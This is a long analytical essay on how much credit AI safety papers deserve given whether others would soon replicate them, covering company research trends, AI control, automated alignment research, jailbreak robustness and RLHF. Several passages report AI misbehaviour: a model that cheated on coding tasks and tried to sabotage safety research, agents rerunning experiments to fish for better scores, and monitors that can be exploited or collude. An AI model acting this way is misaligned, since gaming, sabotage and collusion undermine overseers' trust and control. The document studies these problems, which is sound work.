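Critch gave agent foundations only 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, because he thought it was the best area for questioning the assumptions behind other safety work. Researchers get that educational benefit even if another group would soon have published the same theorem, so he didn't want to discourage people from entering crowded fields to learn, as long as they didn't assume the field needed their ideas.

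Critch's neglect scores don't all measure the same thing. Human-robot interaction was already an established field in 2020, but he wanted most of machine learning to move into it and scored it against that ideal. He said that readers who only wanted to know the field's size should lower each year's score by a point. The lower scores are the right ones for judging whether someone else would have found a result.

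Critch expected that, in general, the topics that stayed neglected would be both hard and unprofitable. He was most worried about failures that are nobody's fault. His example was a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody checked the insurance. The doctor, the office administrator, the insurer and the patient could each have prevented it, and none of them wanted it. He expected companies to work hard on harms they were obviously responsible for and neglect those that arise between several companies' AI systems. This is compatible with his score of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning, because he expected that field to grow as a way to make AI more capable, without becoming any more concerned with society.

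### What AI companies were publishing by 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to help outside funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, put each into the category that fitted it best, and predicted how the companies' interest would change.

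| Topic | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that would be safer from the start) | 2 | 3% | Little change in incentives |
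| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models built to show a flaw for study) | 1 | 1% | Little change in incentives |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Little change in incentives |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also examined three incentives for safety research: a better reputation with customers and recruits, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. RLHF offers all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break rules on harmful content, and much more helpful.

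A popular category can include work that companies have little reason to do. Human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers, but it included debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Debate was years from practical use, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods they could use sooner. An outsider's paper on debate might therefore be hard to replace. Evaluations are another exception, because a company has a motive to make the tests of its own models too easy.

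For model organisms, all three incentives looked weak or negative. Customers and journalists weren't asking for this research, and publicity about deliberately misaligned models could alarm them. Good evidence that models can deceive people might lead to new regulation, and a company that knew about a flaw might be easier to sue for negligence. Since model organisms are simpler than the best models, Delaney and colleagues thought studying them would teach companies less about improving their products.

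The founders of all three companies had wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Delaney and colleagues left this motive out of their analysis because it was unclear which topics it would lead staff to choose, and because the companies might become more driven by profit. They did allow that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered model organisms, might keep studying them against its commercial interests.

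### How the forecasts turned out

Critch was right that interpretability would become crowded, and it happened well before 2030. By mid-2024 it accounted for nearly a quarter of the companies' safety papers, and it was the largest safety topic in the 2026 count of conference papers. Companies still work on it. For example, a December 2025 entry in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog* describes training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity, partly to uncover misalignment.

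It's less clear that he was right about the reason. If developers needed interpretability to ship products, all the companies would presumably have invested heavily in it, but Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found. They suspected that Anthropic's values and history explained this better than commercial incentives did. They thought the economic benefits were indirect and that most customers wouldn't notice the research, although it might help with hiring. University researchers can do a lot of interpretability research without the largest models, and they had their own reasons to publish.

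If anything, Critch's forecast for agent foundations was too optimistic. By 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The area is still neglected, but partly because the people who knew it best gave up on it, so its neglect is a poor reason to expect much from the next paper.

Delaney and colleagues counted agent foundations as part of safety by design, where they also expected little research from companies. But a British government agency had committed £59 million to a method in that category for building AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Companies can ignore a topic that is well funded elsewhere, so a forecast of what companies will do can't by itself show that a result would be slow to arrive.

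The evidence on multi-agent safety is thinner. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) lists a finding that organisations of AI agents scored higher on business goals, and lower on ethics, than single agents built from the same model. The explanation was that responsibility was spread among the agents, much as in Critch's medical example. This one finding doesn't establish that companies have taken up the topic. The starting figure of zero was also too low, because Google DeepMind was already doing related work in 2024 that wasn't among the 80 papers because of its titles or first authors.

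The forecast for model organisms was the least accurate. In late 2025 Anthropic released a public copy of a model built for practising audits and compared lie-detection methods on a varied set of dishonest models. That November it published a study of a model trained in real coding environments from Claude's development, which IBTimes UK covered in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more generally, as the researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours. It also tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic had it help with the work.

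### Incentives or safety-minded staff

Some of this error came from misjudged incentives. The cheating model had a fault that could turn up in Anthropic's own products, so it was more useful to the company than a simple laboratory example would have been. Fear of bad publicity did not stop Anthropic either. In Anthropic (2026), a report on that summer's tests, researchers looked for misbehaviour in leading models from six companies, including their own.

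Companies can also create obligations for themselves, which the three incentives don't quite cover. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act against people's interests. They described the report as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might impose later. The policy creates a kind of incentive, but Anthropic wrote it and was founded partly to reduce such risks, so it is hard to separate the incentive from the founders' values.

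Comparing companies helps separate the effect of commercial incentives from that of safety-minded staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products and face similar laws, so commercial incentives should lead them to do similar amounts of this work. But the clearest examples come from Anthropic, where the approach began. OpenAI's June 2025 study of emergent misalignment also used models trained to misbehave, but it followed up another group's discovery. Safety-minded staff therefore probably explain most of the error, and Delaney and colleagues had half expected it.

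The reason others would study a topic matters when dividing up credit. If Anthropic would have done the same work within months, an outside group's paper on model organisms is replaceable, whatever Anthropic's motives. But if Anthropic's staff chose the topic because they worry about existential risk, the safety movement as a whole can still claim credit for the result, as a donor who funds two competing groups can claim credit whichever one produces it.

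Topics that depend on particular people can also disappear from a company, or move with those people to another. In 2023 OpenAI researchers published work on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, to imitate people supervising AI more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, moved to Anthropic and is an author of its 2026 study of the same problem. Someone who had predicted that OpenAI would continue the research would have been right that it would continue, but wrong about where.

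### Working on what companies will need later

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris described using forecasts of this kind to choose research topics. He imagined a company called Magma that is about to build transformative AI and thinks it has to use it because less careful rivals are close behind. He expected that Magma, without his help, would use AI systems to check other systems' answers and would test its models by giving them fake opportunities to seize power. Most of this would be obvious to Magma's staff, so he looks for research that would improve on the plan they would otherwise follow.

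In practice, this means working on problems that companies don't study yet but will need to solve later. Companies will probably produce a result themselves if they already want it, while a paper whose result they never want may go unused, roughly as Mendel's did.

To follow the rule, one must also estimate how long the research takes. Suppose companies notice a problem one year before they deploy a dangerous system. If they can solve it in three months, an earlier paper changes little. If the solution takes three years of steps that must be done in order, they will be too late unless somebody has already done at least two years of that work. The best topics for an outsider are therefore those that take a long time to research and that companies will notice late.

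Control is a good example of the rule. Shlegeris and three colleagues proposed, among other methods, having a weaker but trusted model screen code written by a stronger model for backdoors. The three companies had published nothing on control by July 2024. In late 2025 Anthropic published a tool for strengthening the simulated attacks that researchers use to test such safeguards. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the control paper, also helped write Anthropic's sabotage report.

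Companies' interest in control doesn't show that somebody would soon have written the control paper anyway, because the paper may have caused that interest. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. To value the paper, a judge has to estimate when companies would have started working on control without it, and the date they actually started is only the earliest possible answer.

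Shlegeris wasn't sure that this planning had helped him much. He guessed that his previous year's research was perhaps twice as good as it would have been with almost no thought about the future. He might have done about as well by deciding that it would be nice to know what happens inside neural networks and then doing good science. His rule also assumes that companies handle alignment sensibly. If Magma skips even the obvious precautions, a clever addition to its plan would help little, and persuading it to be careful would do more good.

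### AI systems as the next researchers

A topic can also stop being neglected if AI systems learn to do the research, even when no more people take it up. Two tests from 2026 come close to measuring this directly, because researchers gave AI agents a problem that people had already solved and hid the solution.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper did better but still didn't match the human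 method's gain, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering and proposed directions much like those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. The original authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but a second model, tried on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

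Agents also struggled when scientists suggested the next step. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents existing papers with their code and data, along with a scientist's idea for a follow-up. None of the agents' 135 submissions met all three of the benchmark's conditions.

In all of these tests, people chose the question. An agent that can answer questions on request won't replace a paper on a question nobody else has thought to ask, such as the paper that first reported emergent misalignment.

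Models have done much better on safety problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on the problem that Leike had brought from OpenAI. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if the strong model reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. A team of agents reached 0.97 in five more days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

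In an August 2026 study, Anthropic's agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Wen and colleagues think it is already practical to automate this kind of research.

### Why easily checked results lose the most credit

An agent that usually fails can still be a good researcher if its successes are easy to recognise. Suppose each attempt costs $200 and has a 1% chance of working. With an automatic score, a company can keep trying until an attempt works, which takes 100 attempts and $20,000 on average. If an expert has to spend two days judging each attempt, the same success also takes 200 days of the expert's time. Good experts are scarce, so few people would run such a search.

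Whether a result can be checked automatically has a large effect on a paper's credit. Suppose two papers on quiet topics each have a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year. A year from now, agents raise the rate to 5 a year (an average wait of about ten weeks) for the result with an automatic score, but only double it for the result that needs expert judgement. With a fixed deadline at five years, the easily checked paper keeps almost none of its credit and the other keeps 0.64. If both results instead do good every year until they become obsolete in year five, the easily checked paper gets credit for 1.2 years of benefit and the other for 4.1.

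Progress has also been fast where scoring is automatic. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports the results of a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two slightly older models mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas and set the record.

The discount should be smaller if the score is a poor measure of what developers need. In Epoch's test, both models reran nearly identical experiments to make a useless method look better by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain from the weak-to-strong study vanished in production. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that its tests only approximate real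 misbehaviour, and that the new training may have damaged abilities that the tests didn't measure. A paper by human researchers that shows which improvements survive in real products would be much harder to replace than one that raises a score.

Once somebody has built a trustworthy test for deception, people and AI agents can easily improve scores on it. That is a reason to give more credit to the paper that introduced the test and less to each later improvement.

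Somebody also has to decide to run the agents. Wen and colleagues say that there are many more exciting directions in alignment than researchers to pursue them, so even a result that takes little work may be delayed. Companies already use models heavily in their own research. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol did the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's estimate that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. These examples show what AI can do for a company with plenty of computing power, but not that anyone would use that power to study a particular safety question.

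### Leaving social choice to future AI

Computational social choice is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Critch expects society to need algorithms to govern other algorithms, because events will happen too fast for people to monitor. But he thinks it would be a "terrible idea" to let future AI systems work out the principles, even if they could, because people who hadn't studied the questions would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

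What people have already learned keeps its value even if an AI could write the same papers, as with practice at alignment research. They need that knowledge less for checking a theorem about voting rules, which a computer can do, than for choosing which rule to use. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a capable AI could teach people what they need to know, but they would then be relying on the same AI for both the proposal and the education they need to judge it.

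In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch also objected to a plan in which somebody builds a superintelligent machine, aligns it with its creator, and asks it how society should work. He called the plan mathematically valid but didn't expect it to happen, because political tensions would rise as powerful institutions came close to having such a machine. Each would want the machine to follow its own values, and the plan would give them a reason to race.

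He also doubts that there is a single set of human values for an AI to find. Some people would accept a 1% chance of dying to double their lifespan, while others are happy to live to eighty and wouldn't take the risk. An AI could calculate the consequences for both groups, but they would still need a method for making joint decisions that both had reason to accept. If people wait for an AI to propose that method, they may have to agree on it while their institutions are already competing to control the AI.

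## Whether robustness research deserves low weight

Robustness, the usual example of a replaceable topic, covers two quite different problems. Out-of-distribution robustness is robustness to unfamiliar conditions, such as when a self-driving car meets weather unlike anything in its training data. Adversarial robustness is robustness to deliberate attack, such as when a user tries to get a chatbot's help with a weapon. Only the second problem involves an attacker who looks for weaknesses and can change tactics when defences improve.

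Someone who gives robustness papers low weight may believe that the topic is crowded, that other people will solve the problem in time, or that the fixes companies make will also prevent rare catastrophic failures. Evidence for one of these beliefs may not support the others. Thousands of researchers can work on a problem for ten years without solving it, and a company can fix every failure its customers complain about while missing one that happens once in a million uses.

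### Unfamiliar conditions

Critch's 2020 scores for robustness cover only robustness to unfamiliar conditions. He gave the area 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, his lowest score, and 4 for educational value. He scored its neglect at 5 in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and forecast 1 for 2030. Companies can't release products that break whenever conditions change, so he thought "myopic commercial incentives" would always keep them working on it. He thought robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, but expected even that to change by 2030.

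He had two reasons for the low helpfulness score. He thought companies would mostly use progress on robustness to release more AI products sooner. He also believed that people in the field rarely think deeply about society or human values, and are therefore collectively blind to the consequences of what they build. Neither reason depends on replaceability, so he would have given a robustness paper a low score even if nobody else could have written it.

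A commenter disputed the first reason. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so a robustness paper would change the release date but not the released product's reliability. The commenter thought that companies also consider other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, and its prototype scores 5 and 4. Without a robustness paper, the company improves both by half a point and releases a product with a reliability of 5.5. With a paper that adds a full point to reliability, the company can immediately release a safer product, with a reliability of 6.

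Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. That seems plausible for driverless taxis, which a regulator can take off the road, but less so for chatbots, which still regularly made things up when companies released them.

Critch's scores are also in some tension with each other. If the topic is crowded enough that a paper's benefit would have come about without it, so would the harm of bringing products forward.

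Critch did think the subject was worth learning about, because of a problem with society handing a great many decisions to AI. Suppose people delegate a million tasks to AI systems, and any one of them could end in catastrophe. For people to be even 55% sure that all of them will go safely, each one must have about a 99.99994% chance of going safely. They may have seen the system succeed a thousand times in a controlled setting, but they need to know whether it will succeed a million times as the setting changes. The commenter pointed out that this is more or less what robustness researchers are trying to find out, which makes 1 out of 10 look harsh.

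Some topics within this crowded area had received little attention. The paper that Critch found most valuable for existential safety was Thomas Dietterich's 2018 essay on making human organisations robust as well as the AI they use. It had eight citations when Critch wrote.

### Attacks by other AI systems

The main argument for giving robustness more weight is that attackers, possibly including other AI systems, may deliberately exploit a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Woodside, who gave adversarial robustness the highest possible score for importance, imagine developers building one model to rate how well actions fit human values, then training a second model to get high ratings from the first. If the first model has weaknesses, the second can learn to exploit them instead of behaving well. The same problem arises when one AI system monitors another for destructive behaviour.

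They also thought that making models generally more capable barely helped. In 2022 no model was as robust as a person even at recognising handwritten digits, one of the simplest tasks in machine learning. The standard defences also made image models much less accurate on ordinary images. This loss of accuracy matters for the argument from commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to adopt a defence that makes its product worse for ordinary users.

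One criticism of robustness research is that most researchers study small, predefined types of changes to images and ignore unforeseen attacks. Another is that results for images haven't carried over well to text. A third is that a robust monitor is useless if it colludes with the system it monitors.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI developed the worry about AI attackers in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for aligning a powerful system depend on weaker "helper" systems to train or check it. FAR.AI rated the risk that the main system will exploit the helper as high when the main system learns to seek the helper's approval, as in RLHF, and lower when people use the helper only for a final inspection.

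Being better than people at a task doesn't seem to protect a system from attack. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train the program. They had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to beat this way, since the point of the game is to withstand an opponent. Image models were also vulnerable. One of the best defences of 2022 could guarantee correct answers for only 54.6% of standard test images when an attacker made changes too small for people to see, while the best undefended systems got 91% of unaltered images right.

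FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that somebody would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that somebody would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. These are subjective guesses, but the standard for a solution was low. The problem counted as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller losses were still possible.

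The 45% is partly a forecast about commercial incentives. In 2023 few people were losing much money to attacks on AI. FAR.AI expected that once a large part of the world economy depended on AI systems, spending on robustness would rival all of today's spending on information security, and AI would do some of the research. Cryptography gives some hope that defenders can eventually win. For decades codebreakers defeated most new ciphers, but the standard the United States adopted in 2001 has held up so far. On this forecast, commercial spending solves the robustness problem, but only after the first dangerous systems exist.

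FAR.AI still preferred to work on "fault tolerant" alignment methods, which would work even if some of the AI systems involved remained vulnerable. Hardly anyone was working on these methods, whereas FAR.AI described adversarial robustness as well studied, with only modest progress.

Some safety researchers think FAR.AI overstated the danger for tasks where no single mistake does much harm. If a model starts exploiting its AI judge, people can notice, correct the judge and continue training. FAR.AI accepted that this works as long as people recognise the problem before the model has done serious damage. So robustness matters most where a single failure can do serious harm, or where people can't tell good work from bad.

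### Catastrophic misuse

A person can also be the attacker. According to *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), a future model could help somebody build a biological weapon or carry out a huge cyberattack, and developers couldn't yet make models refuse reliably. Users could get past refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, but Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, estimated that about 90% of published defences were roughly useless.

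The argument assumes that the most dangerous models stay on company servers and that attackers can use them there. Better refusals do little for a model that anyone can download, since a malicious user can retrain it. The post's author also asked for less than the title might suggest. He thought adversarial robustness should make up at most 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work, partly to draw the much larger academic field towards more useful versions of the problem.

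One objector doubted that companies needed better robustness than they already had, and later expanded this objection into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. *Managing catastrophic misuse* suggests that a company could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who prove their identity. Several other models would monitor the questions customers ask the biology model, and people would review the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught misusing the model and report them to the police.

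The monitors wouldn't have to be very good. Suppose a weapons project needs a hundred answers, and the monitors catch each dangerous question with a probability of only 5%. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 - 0.95^100 = 0.994

This would be practical for the company if the monitors raised false alarms on at most one in a thousand harmless questions, which is few enough for people to check.

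This works only if each question gives the monitors an independent chance of catching the attacker. If an attacker finds a disguise that fools all of them, it may work a hundred times in a row. The objector thought this unlikely, because attackers couldn't practise without risking a ban. The chance of catching the attacker also depends on how many answers the attacker needs, and would fall to 40% if ten were enough.

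The post's author replied that the monitors are AI systems too, so making them more robust would make the scheme cheaper. At wages of $5 to $15 an hour, having people read every question from a typical subscriber would cost $6 to $19 a month, out of a $20 subscription. If monitors could safely discard 99% of the questions, that cost would fall by 99%.

By the end of the exchange, the two agreed that robustness would help and disagreed mainly about whether companies could manage without it. If they can, a robustness paper makes protection cheaper, which is worth much less than preventing a catastrophe that nothing else would have stopped. This and FAR.AI's preference for fault-tolerant methods are further reasons for low weight that don't depend on replaceability.

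### Whether more capable models are more robust

Companies might also solve robustness without working on it, if models become more robust by becoming more capable. A robustness paper would then be replaceable even if no one else were studying the subject.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was happening in *Safetywashing*, named after their word for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Hendrycks is a co-author. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. From these they calculated the single capability score that best captured the differences between the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and a negative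 correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For image models, they used accuracy on a standard set of photographs as the capability score.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 97.9% |
| Questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| Standard language questions with misleading changes | 65.5% |
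| A harder version of the same test | 45.8% |
| Automated jailbreaks, first set | -28.4% |
| Jailbreaks that people wrote | -31.4% |
| Small calculated changes to images | -41.8% |
| Automated jailbreaks, second set | -42.8% |

For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. The hard photographs are the closest to Critch's unfamiliar conditions, and the more capable models almost always did better on them. The misleading changes to language questions barely changed the correlation, which was already 61.7% for the original questions. The more capable models were no safer against jailbreaks and calculated changes to images, and often did slightly worse.

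Ren and colleagues quote arguments on both sides and conclude that they are a poor guide, since the answer depended on which test was used. For example, a sceptic might say that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks, and a defender might answer that intelligent people still fall for optical illusions.

A high correlation is still weak evidence that scaling (training larger models with more computing power) will solve a problem in time. It shows that more capable models tend to score higher, but three models' scores could be as close as 60%, 61% and 62%. To forecast a solution, one also needs to know how quickly scores rise and how high they have to get. Ren and colleagues did look at how steeply some scores rose with capability, but even if scores rise steeply, a test of a few thousand questions is too small to measure a failure that happens once in a million.

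Low and negative correlations are just as easy to overinterpret. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that the test is any good. It also doesn't show that capability can never help. The companies that made the models had put different amounts of effort into teaching them to refuse, so a small model with careful safety training could easily beat a large one without it. For the calculated changes to images, the comparison included only models trained to resist attack. That training tends to reduce accuracy, so part of the negative correlation may come from how much accuracy each developer was willing to give up.

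Correlations can also change. Ren and colleagues suggest that if a widely used technique makes robustness improve with scale, researchers can move on to other problems. That is sensible advice for choosing a topic, but it would be a bad way to assign credit. Suppose somebody publishes such a technique, every developer adopts it, and robustness rises with each larger model. A judge who looked only at the new correlation would conclude that scaling had solved the problem and give no credit to the paper that made the improvement possible.

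Later tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute also found that scaling isn't enough to stop jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. The improvements had come from companies putting engineers on the problem, so future robustness depends largely on whether companies choose to pay for that work.

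### What companies had achieved by 2026

Companies have made a lot of progress against jailbreaks where they have tried hardest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as long to get past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. But they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's December 2025 summary, reports that protection still varied between companies.

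Protection also varied by subject. Davies reported that experts needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than those that companies keep on their own servers.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

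All four companies sell similar products, so commercial incentives alone can't explain this gap. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards built entirely from defences that other developers were already running, so the companies with weak safeguards weren't waiting for a discovery. Another paper on defences would have done little for them unless it made the defences cheaper or easier to adopt. The possibility that a company may not use a published result is a reason to give such papers less weight, though not the reason people usually give.

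The gap was still there in November, though these figures come from a different tester and aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%.

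Even 1.4% is high if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 50 attempts would give a 50% chance of success against Astra, and about 12 would do the same against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that monitors its users may stop an attacker long before the fiftieth. But then the protection comes from monitoring as well as the model's refusals, much as the objector from Redwood Research proposed.

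Downloadable models are still harder to safeguard. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but it might not survive further training. Companies that sell access through their own servers have less reason to solve this problem, so a paper on it may be harder to replace.

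Commercial attention is still growing. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate the severity of jailbreaks on a common scale, as security engineers already do for software flaws. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis launched an index that includes how well refusals hold up under attack and also marks models down for refusing harmless requests (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). If customers start using such rankings to choose models, companies with weak safeguards will have more reason to improve them.

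### Rare catastrophic failures

Companies can work hard to prevent a rare disaster once somebody has named it and built a test for it, so they don't leave all catastrophic failures to safety researchers. Most customers never ask about pathogens, yet companies have defended their models far better against jailbreaks for biological misuse than against jailbreaks for more ordinary harms. Governments test for biological misuse, and several companies have made promises about it in their safety policies.

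Companies have less reason to work on disasters that nobody has named, and testing doesn't easily find them. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a company would need about three million trials without a failure, under the same conditions the system will meet in use. A popular product gets that many uses quickly, so its developer will find and fix rare failures that do little harm. This doesn't work for catastrophes, because the first few would do great harm before anyone could fix the cause.

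A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it has about as much financial reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it as one a thousand times worse. The objector to the misuse post was right that a serious attack would threaten an AI company's business. That gives the company a motive to reduce the risk, but not by as much as would be best for everyone else.

Redwood Research, a safety-minded group, tried directly to reach extreme reliability, the kind of robustness that matters most for existential risk. As practice for avoiding real catastrophes, it tried to train a system never to produce a description of somebody getting hurt. The task was deliberately simple, but the team fell well short. The system still failed on randomly chosen text, and after the team published the work, one member took about 40 minutes to find an extremely violent passage that the system rated as almost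 certainly harmless.

### How much weight is left

Nobody in these debates disputes that robustness is crowded. Critch, Hendrycks and FAR.AI all scored it low on neglectedness, and it made up 13% of the companies' safety papers up to mid-2024. But if Carlini is right that nine in ten defences are roughly useless, the number of papers greatly overstates how quickly people are finding defences that work.

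Adversarial robustness also remains unsolved despite the crowding. If FAR.AI's odds from 2023 are still about right, there is only a one-in-five chance that somebody will solve it before transformative AI. Someone who solved the whole problem today would therefore keep about 80% of the credit under the fixed-deadline formula, compared with 8% for the paper on the busy topic.

Hardly any paper solves the whole problem, though. A typical one raises the score on a standard image benchmark by a point or two, which several other groups could do within a year. However unlikely a full solution is, such a paper deserves little credit unless it brings that solution closer.

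A single weight for robustness will be too high for some papers and too low for others. Low weight seems right for a paper that helps cars recognise pedestrians in fog, because the problem costs car companies money and shows up in their own data, and capable image models are already improving on hard photographs. A paper that keeps an AI monitor reliable while a more capable model tries to fool it is also a robustness paper, but there is much less reason to expect somebody else to write it in time. Most of the researchers who make the field look crowded have been working on small changes to images. By July 2026, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of nearly 200 people, was calling reliability "the underserved frontier", meaning both making AI systems safe and being able to prove it.

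## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Judging a robustness paper means guessing what companies will do next, whereas companies have already adopted RLHF. The method began as a safety project and became part of the most successful AI product of its time, so people who disagree about what its inventors changed can at least base their arguments on what happened.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

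Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of an AI system controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If two clips score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

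exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The system then practised by trial and error to get high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, said they were motivated partly by the worry that AI systems would pursue goals that people don't share. They cite ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make that approach work on much harder tasks.

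Paul Christiano, who led the project at OpenAI, describes its later history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He tried the method on language models in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which got it working in 2019, and a follow-up paper made it nearly ready for products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) then applied it to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked the model's answers to train a reward model, which then scored the model's answers in further training. People preferred answers from a small version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

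OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, Christiano published a defence of his work from 2017 to 2020. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. They therefore had little interest in the problem he cared about more, which is what to do when people can't tell whether an AI's work is good. He wanted to get RLHF working so that researchers would move on to its failures. Proposals such as debate also need a model that learns from expensive judgments, so they build directly on RLHF.

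Critics objected that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that RLHF didn't yet matter much to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected that plenty of other people would have built it by the time it did matter. He also thought that holding RLHF back would leave people underestimating what models could do, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they found out.

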